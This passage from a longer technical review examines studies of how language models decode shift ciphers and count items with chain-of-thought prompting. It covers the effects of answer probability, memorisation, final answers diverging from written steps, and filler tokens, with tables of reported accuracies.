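The three models were GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Prabhakar and colleagues wanted strong models because these follow the format of a worked example and seldom miscopy letters from the prompt. They ran each test once at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. The errors they attribute to noisy reasoning therefore arise while the network is working out which letter should come next, not from random sampling.

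### Four ways to pose the problem

Under rot-4, "mariner" becomes "qevmriv". The table shows what each prompt would lead a model to write for this word. "Mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, which makes the shift wrap around at the end of the alphabet.

| Prompt | Help in the prompt | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | One solved example | mariner |
| Text-CoT | The example decoded one letter per line | q → m, e → a, v → r and so on, then "mariner" |
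| Math-CoT | A numbered alphabet (a = 0, b = 1 ...) and a formula | q → (16 − 4) mod 26 = 12 → m and so on, then "mariner" |
| Number-CoT | The formula, with numbers in place of all letters | 16 → (16 − 4) mod 26 = 12 and so on, then 12,0,17,8,13,4,17 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. It averaged 32% with Text-CoT. It did better with Math-CoT but was still far from reliable at many shifts. With Number-CoT it was nearly perfect throughout, and its few failures occurred mostly because it added extra sub-steps and reached the 200-token limit.

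Prabhakar and colleagues argue that this pattern fits neither pure rule-following nor pure recall. GPT-4's performance on the number task, which has the same structure as the cipher, shows that it has the reasoning abilities needed to decode shift ciphers almost perfectly. If written steps made it follow the rule exactly, its accuracy would have been higher than 32%. Recall can't explain the improvement from zero to 32% either, since most shifts are too rare online for GPT-4 to have memorized them.

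The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. Besides removing the alphabet, Number-CoT spares the model from having to pick single letters out of a string like "qevmriv", which its tokenizer cuts into irregular pieces, and from having to join letters into a word at the end. A sequence such as 12,0,17,8,13,4,17 also has no familiar near neighbor that the model might produce instead, so the prior has little effect. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 can do the arithmetic, but not that it could decode letters perfectly if it followed the rule. Math-CoT includes the same arithmetic and supplies the position of every letter, so most of the errors that remain with it probably come from reading the enciphered word, converting between letters and numbers, or assembling the answer.

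Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed trends similar to GPT-4's. Llama 3.1's training data included chains of thought, so it wrote out steps even when the prompt had no example of them. The standard prompt was therefore not really direct prompting for Llama 3.1, but Text-CoT still raised its accuracy.

### The curve each explanation predicts

If GPT-4 is neither following the rule exactly nor just remembering, the way its accuracy changes from shift to shift may show what it is doing. Prabhakar and colleagues drew the curve that each type of reasoning would produce on its own:

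| Type of reasoning | Accuracy from shift 1 to shift 25 | Effect of the word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic (exact rule-following) | 100% at every shift | None |
| Noisy, always shifting backward | Falls steadily | None |
| Noisy, taking the shorter direction | Falls until 13, then rises again | None |
| Memorization | Follows the shift's frequency online, with by far the highest point at 13 | None |
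| Probabilistic | No particular shape | Probable words score much higher |

These types can combine, and they seem to in GPT-4's results with Text-CoT. Accuracy falls from shift 1 to shift 12, jumps at 13, and recovers toward shift 25. Throughout, it is much higher for the top bin than for the bottom bin.

The noisy versions assume that each written step hides several smaller operations. A line such as "q → m" is one written step, but to get it right the model must in effect move four places through the alphabet. By the shorter direction, a shift of n takes min(n, 26 − n) places. If each place carries an independent 1% chance of error, and a single error spoils the word, a seven-letter word comes out right with probability

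0.99^(7 × min(n, 26 − n)).

| Shift | 1 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter direction | 93% | 75% | 43% | 40% | 66% | 93% |
| Always backward | 93% | 75% | 43% | 40% | 24% | 17% |

The two versions agree up to shift 13 and then separate. GPT-4's recovery at the highest shifts therefore favors the shorter direction.

Neither version allows for a peak at 13, which should be the hardest shift of all if the model takes the shorter route. The results for individual shifts show how badly the noise model fails there. With Text-CoT on rot-4, GPT-4 decoded 53% of the top bin and 8% of the bottom bin. One can work out the error rate per place that would give these scores, and then use it to predict rot-13:

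| | Accuracy on rot-4 | Implied error per place | Predicted accuracy on rot-13 | Actual accuracy on rot-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable words | 53% | 2.2% | 13% | 70% |
| Least probable words | 8% | 8.6% | under 0.1% | 26% |

Rot-13 is a good test for memorization because it is the most common shift online and also the hardest when decoding in the shorter direction around the alphabet. Memorization should therefore raise accuracy on it, while difficulty should lower it. Rot-1 and rot-3 are also common online, but they are easy, so high accuracy on them could come from either memorization or ease. GPT-4's accuracy also peaked at rot-13 with Math-CoT, where the formula for 13 is no easier than the formula for 12.

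The rest of the curve is weaker evidence for the specific mechanism of noisy steps. Accuracy would fall from shift 1 to shift 12 if GPT-4 counted through the alphabet and sometimes made mistakes. But it would fall in much the same way if GPT-4 had learned associations between letters, and had learned them better for nearby letters. Training text contains many alphabetical lists in which f follows e, and far fewer passages that connect e with p. The formula describes both cases about equally well, so "implicit steps" is best taken as a measure of difficulty, not a record of operations inside the network.

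### Letters shifted the wrong way

The letters that GPT-4 wrote in its steps give more direct evidence that it uses both directions. For each letter, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out which shift would have produced it. They plotted the results for shifts 20 to 23, with Text-CoT and with Math-CoT. Each plot had one peak at the correct shift n and another at 26 − n.

For example, to decode the letter g in rot-20, a model can go back 20 places or forward 6, and both give m. If it confuses the two and goes back 6 places, it gets a, as if the cipher were rot-6. A small counting error would give a neighbor of m, such as l or n, so small random errors can't explain the second peak. Confusion between the directions is the most natural explanation. The peak also appeared with Math-CoT, even though the formula there specifies subtraction.

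This finding complicates the argument that the peak at rot-13 is evidence of memorization. Shifting a letter 13 places forward or backward gives the same result, because the alphabet has 26 letters. A model that shifts in the wrong direction therefore still gets the right answer on rot-13, but gets a wrong letter on rot-12 or rot-14. Some of the peak at 13 could come from this difference, a possibility Prabhakar and colleagues do not consider.

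Shifting in the wrong direction is unlikely to explain most of the peak at rot-13, however. In 2023, GPT-4's wrong answers to rot-10 sentences were mostly unrelated to the input, rather than the sentences that a wrong-direction shift would produce. This suggests that GPT-4 was unfamiliar with rot-10, and the most obvious explanation for its better results on rot-13 is that it knew that cipher. With Text-CoT, GPT-4 also reached a right answer after wrong steps more often on rot-13 than on rot-4, as if it could also decode the word without relying on those steps. Counting wrong-direction letters at shifts 12 and 14 would show how much of the peak they account for. If they are rare there, memorization explains nearly all of it.

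### The regression and the size of the probability effect

Curves for the top and bottom bins don't separate all of these influences, so Prabhakar and colleagues also fitted their logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. Output log-probability, the frequency of the shift, the shift n and min(n, 26 − n) all had significant effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). Input log-probability had no significant effect, and it could hardly have mattered because the enciphered words are nearly all gibberish.

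An earlier version of the paper did not include n as a separate variable, so it treated shifts of n and 26 − n as equally difficult. Prabhakar and colleagues had already found the other three effects with that simpler model. The significant effect of n in the later version means that the two halves of the curve are not mirror images and that the shorter-direction model is only an approximation.

The p-values exaggerate the amount of independent evidence, because the 12,500 answers come from only 500 words, each appearing 25 times. The frequency variable has only 25 values, one per shift, and the value for rot-13 is far above the rest. The frequency coefficient therefore depends heavily on GPT-4's performance on rot-13. Anything else that makes this shift easier would also raise the coefficient, including the fact that shifting 13 letters in the wrong direction gives the same answer. The evidence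 for the effect of output probability is much broader, since it comes from hundreds of words and all of the shifts.

The paper gives p-values but no coefficients, so it doesn't provide an odds ratio per unit of log-probability. The scores for the top and bottom bins give a rougher idea of the size of the effect:

| Text-CoT, GPT-4 | Most probable words | Least probable words | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
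| Rot-4 | 53% | 8% | 45 points | 13 |
| Rot-13 | 70% | 26% | 44 points | 7 |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 70% comes from the second row. Noisy counting can't explain either gap, because words in the bottom and top bins have the same number of letters to shift, over the same distance. The odds ratio is higher for rot-4, which would fit with GPT-4 relying more on its prior when it had learned the cipher less well. But with 100 words in each group, the difference between 13 and 7 could easily be due to chance.

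These gaps show that GPT-4 still depends heavily on answer probability when it decodes letter by letter, but not whether writing out the steps reduced that dependence. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts on both probable and improbable words, so there was no accuracy gap to narrow. At these shifts, a gap in percentage points appeared when GPT-4 wrote out the steps. This does not mean that GPT-4 relied less on its prior with the standard prompt, since scores of zero cannot reveal such reliance.

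### How far the result extends

GPT-2's scores only approximate GPT-4's own prior, and the top and bottom bins differ in more than probability. The top bin consists mostly of real words. GPT-4 was trained on spelling lists, dictionaries and crosswords that contain these words, but probably on very few examples of joining x, c, b, r, o, u and w into "xcbrouw". Some of the gap between the bins may therefore come from difficulty in joining the letters rather than from a bias toward more probable words. The three middle bins and the regression's continuous measure of probability go beyond a simple contrast between words and nonsense, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

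Prabhakar and colleagues estimate the frequency of each shift from counts in the C4 web corpus, assuming that it resembles GPT-4's training data. The assumption is safe for rot-13, which is so much more common than the other shifts that almost any collection of web text would rank it first, but it is much less safe for the order of the rarer shifts, which a few web pages could change.

Each prompt contained one worked example. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a single example still demonstrates several steps, and accuracy hardly changed when they put errors into it, so a second example of the same kind might not have added much. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports similar evidence from a later experiment with direct prompting, in which 50 solved examples covering every letter of the alphabet gave GPT-4o almost no improvement on shifts 6, 9 and 12.

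The choice of task is a more serious limitation. Prabhakar and colleagues chose shift ciphers because difficulty, frequency and answer probability are hard to separate in most other tasks. But the steps in a cipher don't depend on one another. The model can get the third letter wrong and still decode the fourth correctly, whereas a mistake early in a long calculation usually carries through to the end. Decoding a cipher also produces a string of letters that the model can compare with words it knows. An algebra problem doesn't offer such obvious familiar answers for comparison, so the prior might have less effect there, or might act at a different point in the chain.

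### Newer models on the same kind of problem

Accuracy on the original words has risen a great deal since 2024. Chen and colleagues took 25 words from the top bin for each of the 25 shifts and gave the models a short description of the task and an instruction to reason step by step, with no worked example:

| Model | Accuracy over all 25 shifts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% |
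| GPT-4o | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 94% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98% |

Ignoring memorization, we can fit the shorter-direction noise model to these scores to estimate the error rate per place moved, which is about 0.5% for GPT-4o and 0.03% for o3-mini with high effort. o3-mini is a small reasoning model from January 2025, and current models are much stronger. The noise that Prabhakar and colleagues measured in GPT-4 has therefore largely disappeared on words of this length.

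An accuracy of 98% on the top bin doesn't show whether the dependence on answer probability has also disappeared, because accuracy on the bottom bin could be 97% or 70%. Chen and colleagues were testing a way to generate better instructions, so they had no reason to include the improbable words.

Two findings from Chen and colleagues are relevant to the noise account. Their method has a model write a strategy for each of three sample questions and then combine these into one set of instructions. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B from 44% to 61%, and across the largest models it helped more on rare shifts than on common ones. They suggest that the instructions explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. They also found that GPT-4o made errors on rot-10 because it often confused the positions of s and t. Independent random slips would not be so consistent. At least some of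 the noise in these models comes from particular gaps in knowledge, which explicit instructions can fill.

The closest test of answer probability in a newer model comes from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, which compares short texts made of English words with texts made of nonsense words. When GPT-4o had a free choice of format, it listed every letter mapping before it gave its answer. It decoded the following shares of the texts correctly:

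| GPT-4o with written letter mappings | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The gaps are 72, 40 and 36 points, so GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on whether the answer was English, even with letter-by-letter steps. Accuracy on English words falls as the shift grows, as expected from either noise or frequency. Accuracy on nonsense words shows no such trend, though each figure is based on only 25 texts. The benchmark lacks the earlier study's two-token control, so part of the gap may arise because nonsense strings usually break into more tokens than English words.

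GPT-4o's accuracy on individual letters suggests where the difference between English and nonsense texts arises. At shift 3, with decoding and encoding combined, the first letter was right in 98% of outputs for English texts and 94% for nonsense texts. By the third letter, the figures were 100% and 76%. If each letter carried its own independent risk of error, accuracy would be the same at every position. A prior over words would widen the gap in this way, because it provides little information about the next letter until the model has written one or two.

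The same benchmark includes limited tests of two reasoning models whose chains can be read, unlike o1's. QwQ-32B, an open model of modest size, decoded none of the nonsense texts at any of the three shifts. Its chains repeatedly treated the non-English result as a possible error, and it often reached its token limit without giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 had only one nonsense text to decode. Its chain repeatedly returned to the same possible error, but it eventually gave the correct answer. Rechecking therefore explains at least part of the extra length in these two models, though it remains unknown whether it also explains the extra tokens o1 spent on improbable answers.

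## When the final answer departs from the written steps

With letter-by-letter steps, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words in rot-13 and 26% of the least probable. The prior could have caused this gap while GPT-4 was writing the letters, if it made more mistakes on improbable words like "xcbrouw" than on probable ones like "mariner", or afterwards, when GPT-4 joined the letters into a word. To separate the two stages, Prabhakar and colleagues joined the letters in each chain themselves and checked whether they spelled the right word. The share of chains that do is the faithful accuracy, the score GPT-4 would have had if its final answers had always matched its steps.

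Faithful and actual accuracy can differ because the final answer doesn't have to match the steps. After writing S, T, A, Z, GPT-4 can still answer STAY, because those four letters are only part of the context that determines the answer's probabilities. It also writes words in tokens that usually span several letters, so it can't copy the letters one at a time. Answering STAY is wrong if the encoded word was STAZ, but it corrects an error in the steps if the encoded word was STAY.

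### Rescued and spoiled chains

Prabhakar and colleagues give full counts for two ciphers, with 100 words in each row:

| | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, most probable words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, least probable words | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, most probable words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
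| Rot-13, least probable words | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

Adding the first two columns gives faithful accuracy, and adding the first and third gives actual accuracy:

| | Faithful accuracy | Actual accuracy | Change after the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, most probable words | 26% | 53% | +27 |
| Rot-4, least probable words | 21% | 8% | −13 |
| **Gap on rot-4** | **5 points** | **45 points** | **40 points** |
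| Rot-13, most probable words | 16% | 70% | +54 |
| Rot-13, least probable words | 16% | 26% | +10 |
| **Gap on rot-13** | **0 points** | **44 points** | **44 points** |

By these counts, nearly all of the probability sensitivity arises after GPT-4 has written its steps. With 100 words per row, the gap in the steps is uncertain by 10 to 12 points either way, so the prior may also have some effect on the letters. But even the top of that range would be much smaller than the gap in the answers.

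The prior can spoil a correct chain, as in the example of STAZ and STAY, but it rescues wrong chains much more often. On rot-13, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer after 9 of the 16 correct chains for improbable words, but after only 1 of the 16 for probable words. It reached the right answer after 55 of 84 wrong chains for probable words on rot-13, and after 34 of 74 on rot-4. Differences in rescues account for 36 of the 44 points by which the accuracy gap between probable and improbable words widens after the steps on rot-13, and for 33 of the 40 points on rot-4. Most of the gap therefore exists because GPT-4 often corrects its mistakes on probable words but seldom does so on improbable ones.

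Rescues are also better evidence of the prior's influence than spoiled chains are. A model could spoil a chain because it has difficulty joining the letters of an unfamiliar string, without being pulled toward a likelier word, and the counts don't show what the wrong answers were. But joining errors would almost never turn seven letters containing a mistake into exactly the right word, so the correction must come from some other source of information.

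### A conflict over how often the steps were right

Prabhakar and colleagues write that actual accuracy is generally lower than faithful accuracy, and that the drop is larger for improbable words. They support this with a graph of both scores across all the shifts. In the counts above, however, actual accuracy is lower only for improbable words on rot-4. In the other three rows it is higher, by up to 54 points.

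The published version has the same counts and sentence as the preprint. On their conference poster, Prabhakar and colleagues describe the individual steps as "usually correct", which could be true of single letters even if most chains are wrong. If each letter had an independent 77% chance of being right, all seven would be right 16% of the time. But the graph plots the accuracy of the joined letters, so reading "steps" as single letters doesn't resolve the conflict.

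Assuming that someone swapped the rows and columns of the counts would not resolve the discrepancy either. Under that assumption, actual accuracy would be lower than faithful accuracy in three of the four rows, as the text describes. But the drop would be larger for probable words, the opposite of what the text describes, and GPT-4's actual accuracy on rot-13 would be 16% for both kinds of word, rather than the 26% and 70% in the paper's headline result.

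The main result supports the totals for the answers, so the doubt is mainly about the steps. But one other figure is hard to reconcile with those totals. In a passage on sampling, Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 is 30% at temperature 0, but they don't state which words they used. If 30% is the average over all five probability bins, the three middle bins would have to average 18%, which is lower than the score for the least probable words.

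It is fairly safe to conclude that the final step widens the accuracy gap between probable and improbable words, because both the counts and the graph imply it. If the counts are right, GPT-4's chains were mostly wrong, about equally often for both kinds of word, and the prior mainly corrected answers for probable words. If the graph is right, the chains were more accurate than the answers, and the prior mainly introduced errors for improbable words. The estimate that nearly all of the gap arises in the final step holds only if the counts are right. Prabhakar and colleagues have made all of the models' outputs public, so a recount could show which account is right.

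More recent evidence confirms that a model can write correct steps and then give the wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 logic problems that combined True and False values using operators such as AND and OR, some of which had invented names. On 450 problems with seven operations each, Claude made 31 errors, and in all 31 its steps correctly reached True but its final answer was False. When Rao and colleagues showed Claude each of these chains in a new conversation and asked what the last step had computed, it answered correctly every time.

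If these were random copying errors, some would have gone from False to True, but none did. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on a prior for False when uncertainty builds up over a long chain. But the errors largely disappeared at eight operations, which doesn't fit well with that explanation. Fewer than half of the 31 errors recurred when Claude repeated the same problems at temperature 0. In a separate sample of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors with the ordinary prompt and none with a more explicit prompt that made it look up every operation in a truth table.

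### A second route to the answer on rot-13

If the counts are right, it is puzzling that GPT-4's final answers were more accurate on rot-13, the more familiar cipher, than on rot-4, even though its written steps were not. For probable words, 16 chains were correct on rot-13 and 26 on rot-4.

Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has two "paths" to the answer on rot-13. It can use the letters in its written steps, or it can go directly from the enciphered word to the answer because it has memorized the cipher. If it implicitly weighs both, the direct path serves as a backup when the written steps are wrong. Rot-4 is too rare for GPT-4 to have memorized, so it may have only the written steps to use on that cipher.

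We can express this account in Bayesian terms if we treat the chain and the direct route as independent evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior favors STAY over STAZ by 1,000 to 1, a written chain favors the word it spells by 300 to 1, and the direct route favors the correct word by 10 to 1.

| | Chain only | Chain and direct route |
|---|---|---|
| STAZ is correct and the chain spells STAZ | STAY wins by about 3 to 1 | STAZ wins by 3 to 1 |
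| STAY is correct but the chain spells STAZ | STAY wins by about 3 to 1 | STAY wins by about 33 to 1 |

The direct route should make the prior less likely to override a correct chain (first row) and make the model more likely to recover from a wrong one (second row). The counts fit both predictions. For probable words, GPT-4 gave the right answer after 46% of wrong chains on rot-4 and 65% on rot-13. It gave a wrong answer after 27% of correct chains on rot-4 and 6% on rot-13, although that 6% is a single word out of 16.

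Prabhakar and colleagues' main evidence for memorization is the peak in accuracy at rot-13. They take the higher number of rescues of probable words on rot-13, 55 against 34 on rot-4, as some further evidence. That difference could also arise because shifting a letter in the wrong direction gives the wrong letter on rot-4 but not on rot-13, so wrong chains on rot-13 may contain fewer wrong letters and be easier to repair.

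The improbable words are better evidence. For nonsense strings, GPT-4 gave the right answer after a wrong chain 19 times on rot-13 but only once on rot-4. The prior can't have supplied a string like "xcbrouw", and a nearly correct chain doesn't show which letter is wrong, because the corrected string looks no more like English than the faulty one. The information must have come from the enciphered word. GPT-4 had almost certainly never seen "kpoebhj", the rot-13 form of "xcbrouw", so it had probably memorized the correspondence between letters, not whole words.

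A model that knows which letter stands for which should be able to use this knowledge in its written steps too, and GPT-4 seems to have done so to some extent. If 26% of chains are right on rot-4 and errors accumulate with each place moved, only about 1% should be right on rot-13, but 16% are. Even so, it is odd that the chains were so poor when GPT-4 could decode some nonsense words without them, which is another reason to want a recount.

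### Hiding the letters

If GPT-4 can reach the right answer after wrong steps, the letters in those steps might not matter at all. Writing any text might help, because each extra token adds a round of computation before the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this by keeping the format of the steps but removing their results.

In one version of the prompt, the worked example had lines such as "f -> *", with instructions that an asterisk would replace each decoded letter until the final answer. The other version showed the complete example with its letters, then the same example with asterisks. It instructed GPT-4 to keep thinking about the correct letter for each line without writing it down. With both prompts, accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt, which was zero at most shifts.

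In these tests GPT-4 still had to write each enciphered letter on its own line, which solves the problem of separating single letters from irregular tokens. Accuracy didn't improve, so GPT-4 must have needed the decoded letters themselves.

Without written steps to rely on, many of GPT-4's wrong answers were words connected with codes, security or programming, such as "decoded", "encryption", "code cracker" and "Javascript". Every test word had seven letters, so most of these answers don't match the input in length. GPT-4 apparently chose a word that was likely to follow a prompt about ciphers, as it had when it decoded "decision" as "decryption" in the 2023 experiments.

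Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that CoT depends on "self-conditioning", in which the model writes text that makes the correct answer more probable when it reads that text back. They suggest that models of the time could not reason silently unless trained to do so. Consistent with this, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) had earlier found no gain in accuracy when a row of periods replaced the chain.

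This is no longer true of language models in general. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, answering competition math problems without written reasoning, improved from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as a row of numbers before the answer. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in two open models. They placed dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer:

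| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| Recall a number and add to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |

The filler gave no benefit when it came before the question. Brauer and colleagues also looked at the network's internal states at the filler positions. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, they found the first number encoded early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

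To check that the model used this information, they copied its internal states at the filler positions from one problem into another. On the task of adding to a single recalled number, this raised the first problem's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs for the second problem. The model gave that answer 13% of the time.

The asterisk result may therefore be specific to GPT-4 and other models of its time. The experiment would be worth repeating on ciphers with a current model, but success on sums doesn't guarantee success on ciphers. The tasks with filler involve a few intermediate values, while a seven-letter word requires the model to keep seven letters in order and then spell the word. Hidden computation also works differently from written steps. Brauer and colleagues found that with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the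 network's layers as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Once written, a letter becomes input that the whole network can process from the first layer, whereas an asterisk doesn't supply the letter.

### Errors in the worked example

In two other tests, Prabhakar and colleagues let GPT-4 write its own letters but put mistakes in the example it was supposed to imitate. In the first, they replaced each decoded letter in the example with a random one, so the steps turned "fgnl" into w, a, b and i, but the example still ended with the correct answer, "stay". In the second, the description specified rot-13 but the example used a shift of 14.

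Neither change made much difference to GPT-4's accuracy. If GPT-4 had copied the shift from the second example, every letter would have been wrong by one place, so it must have taken the shift from the description and only the layout from the example. The first example shows an answer unrelated to the steps before it, but GPT-4 evidently did not learn from it to ignore its own steps.

The prompts that Prabhakar and colleagues reproduce all use rot-13, the cipher GPT-4 handled best. A misleading example might do more harm on a cipher for which the model depends on the prompt. But the result agrees with earlier work on other tasks. Wang, Min and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) that prompts with invalid reasoning steps kept more than 80–90% of the performance of ordinary CoT prompts.

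These tests don't imply that errors in the model's own steps are harmless. A faulty example in the prompt shows GPT-4 that it should list the letters one by one just as well as a correct example does, but the letters GPT-4 then writes contain information about the word it is decoding.

### How steps can be necessary without determining the answer

In the asterisk tests, GPT-4 could hardly decode anything without written letters, but in the counts it was often right when the letters were wrong. These results are compatible if the model uses the letters as evidence about the answer and combines that evidence with its prior.

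Suppose GPT-4 is decoding "mariner" and writes m, a, r, i, m, e, r. The fifth letter is wrong, and "marimer" is not a word. Of the 175 strings that differ from it in exactly one letter (seven positions with 25 alternatives each), "mariner" is by far the most common English word. The six correct letters leave so few plausible words that the prior is enough to pick out the right one. Without any letters, the prior covers every word GPT-4 could write, and GPT-4 produces "decoded".

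Now suppose the word is "xcbrouw" and GPT-4 gets one letter wrong. There are again 175 neighboring strings, but nearly all are equally unlikely, so the prior doesn't favor the right one. If one of them resembles English, the prior favors a wrong answer.

By a rough calculation, near misses could be common enough to explain the rescues. If each letter is right 77% of the time, independently of the others, 16% of chains are perfect and another 64% contain one or two mistakes. GPT-4 rescued 55 of every 100 probable words on rot-13, so it could have reached that number by repairing only chains with one or two wrong letters. Real mistakes may cluster, especially when GPT-4 confuses the two directions, so the calculation shows only that this explanation is possible.

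The counts alone can't show how much GPT-4's final answer depends on the letters in its chain, because a word that leads to a wrong chain may also be harder to decode by any other route. An experimenter could measure this dependence by writing the chain for the model, changing one letter and checking whether the answer changes with it. The altered letters would spell a common word in some trials and a nonsense string in others. If GPT-4 followed the letters much more often when they spelled a common word, the difference would measure the prior's influence on the last step without depending on how well GPT-4 had decoded the letters.

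## Counting: common numbers against step-by-step enumeration

McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted more accurately when the correct answer was a number that is common in text. Numbering the items one by one should remove most of this advantage, because the model no longer has to choose a number for the whole list at once. The closest test of this, from 2026, used short lists and three open models. Enumeration almost eliminated the models' errors, including a tendency to give certain numbers too often, but those numbers were not always common ones. Written reasoning that does not clearly go item by item has produced weaker results.

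### Common numbers and their neighbors

McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. Some lists repeated one character and others contained different words. They estimated how common each number is from the first billion words of the C4 web corpus. In all four comparisons, accuracy correlated more strongly with a number's frequency than with its size:

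| | Correlation of accuracy with size | Correlation of accuracy with frequency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5, characters | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, characters | 0.76 | 0.88 |

These are rank correlations without their signs. They can't separate the effects of frequency and size on their own, because small numbers tend to be both common and easy to count to. In regressions that included both variables, frequency had a significant effect in all four cases. Size had an additional effect for characters but not for words.

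In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues picked the numbers that are at least twice as frequent as those one or two places away, and compared them with these neighbors. They tested 100 lists of each common length and 25 of each neighboring length. The two groups had the same average length. For example, the neighbors of 30 are 28, 29, 31 and 32, which average 30. Both models were still much more accurate on the common numbers, with both kinds of list (p < 10⁻¹⁵ in each case).

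In one example, GPT-4 answered 30 for both a list of 30 letters and a list of 29. The tendency behind such errors inflates accuracy on common numbers, because a model that answers 30 whenever a list is about that long will be right on every list of exactly 30, even if it can't count that far.

Numbers that stand out from their neighbors in this way are probably mostly round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from that of roundness. People use round numbers for estimates, and a model that can only roughly estimate a list's length may have learned to do the same. Either way, the model's answer depends on which numbers people tend to write as well as on the list.

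How common the items were mattered much less than how common the answer was. Replacing letters with emojis, or common words with rare ones, had small and inconsistent effects, except that GPT-3.5 did clearly worse with emojis. However, *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that counting accuracy depends on what kind of thing is in the list, even when the prompt's wording and the list's makeup stay the same.

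These 2023 results all come from direct answers, because McCoy and colleagues tested prompted steps only on ciphers. The results show that the two models had a prior over numbers, but not how writing out steps affects that prior.

### What enumeration changes

To enumerate a list, a model writes out the items in order, numbers each one, and gives the last number as its answer. This replaces one hard estimate with many easy steps. The model's prior over text also helps with the numbering. In text as a whole, 29 is much rarer than 30, but after item 28 in a numbered list it is almost certain to come next. The prior is less helpful for ciphers, because correct steps can spell an improbable string such as "xcbrouw".

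The model can still skip an item or count one twice. It can also give a final answer that differs from the last number in its count, just as GPT-4 sometimes gave a word that its decoded letters did not spell. Skipping and double counting are probably more likely when the items are identical, as in a list of 29 copies of the letter b, because nothing about an item shows whether the model has already counted it.

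Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, describe such slips with the same kind of formula as the noise model for ciphers. If each step has an error rate of γ, the chance of counting N items correctly is (1 − γ)^N. With a 1% error rate, that is 95% for 5 items, 82% for 20 and 37% for 100. Because accuracy falls smoothly, 29 and 30 items should be almost equally hard (75% and 74%). If a model that enumerates still does much better on 30 than on 29, the likely cause is a prior that favors the more common number.

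Wrong counts can have at least four causes, and enumeration does not help equally with all of them:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Typical sign | Likely effect of enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The model fails to register an item | Errors depend on how visible the items are | Little, if the model also misses the item when listing |
| Tokenization | The model receives text in pieces that don't match the units it must count | Errors depend on how the text splits | Helps, because the model writes each unit separately |
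| Running tally | The model loses its place | Accuracy falls steadily as lists get longer | Helps, but each step can still fail |
| Answer prior | A favored number replaces the count | The same wrong numbers recur | Helps if the model copies its last number |

Asking a model to work in steps doesn't necessarily make it enumerate. The word-counting prompt in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) only adds "Think step by step". A worked example in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) simply gives a total of eight oranges for a list that contains nine.

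### Letters in words

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested GPT-4o and eight open models on 500 English words. They asked how many times a letter occurs in a word, whether the word contains a given string, how many letters it has, and how many of those are distinct. With ordinary questions, GPT-4o scored between 82% and 92% on the four tasks. Most of the open models did much worse. Llama 3, for example, counted the occurrences of a letter correctly only 35% of the time.

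Xu and Ma then compared direct answers with four methods of eliciting reasoning, including CoT prompting and a majority vote over several chains. All four methods greatly improved accuracy, and GPT-4o came close to 100% on every task. The ordinary questions left models free to write out steps. Xu and Ma suspect that some models did, because those models scored considerably better on the ordinary questions than when told to answer with just a number.

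A popular explanation for such errors is tokenization, since a model receives "strawberry" as a few multi-letter pieces. Xu and Ma tested this by feeding words to the models one letter per token. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, which shows that giving a model separate letters is not enough to make it count them correctly. Their conclusion that tokenization is not the cause is too strong, because words are rarely split this way in training and the unfamiliar format may have cancelled out any benefit.

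Xu and Ma did not test whether common answers were easier. GPT-4o became less accurate as words grew beyond ten letters, but longer words both take more counting and have less common answers. Reasoning brought its accuracy close to 100%, leaving few errors to compare. The study shows that written steps fix most letter-counting errors in a strong 2024 model, but not how many of those errors came from a bias toward common answers.

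### Short lists and favored wrong answers

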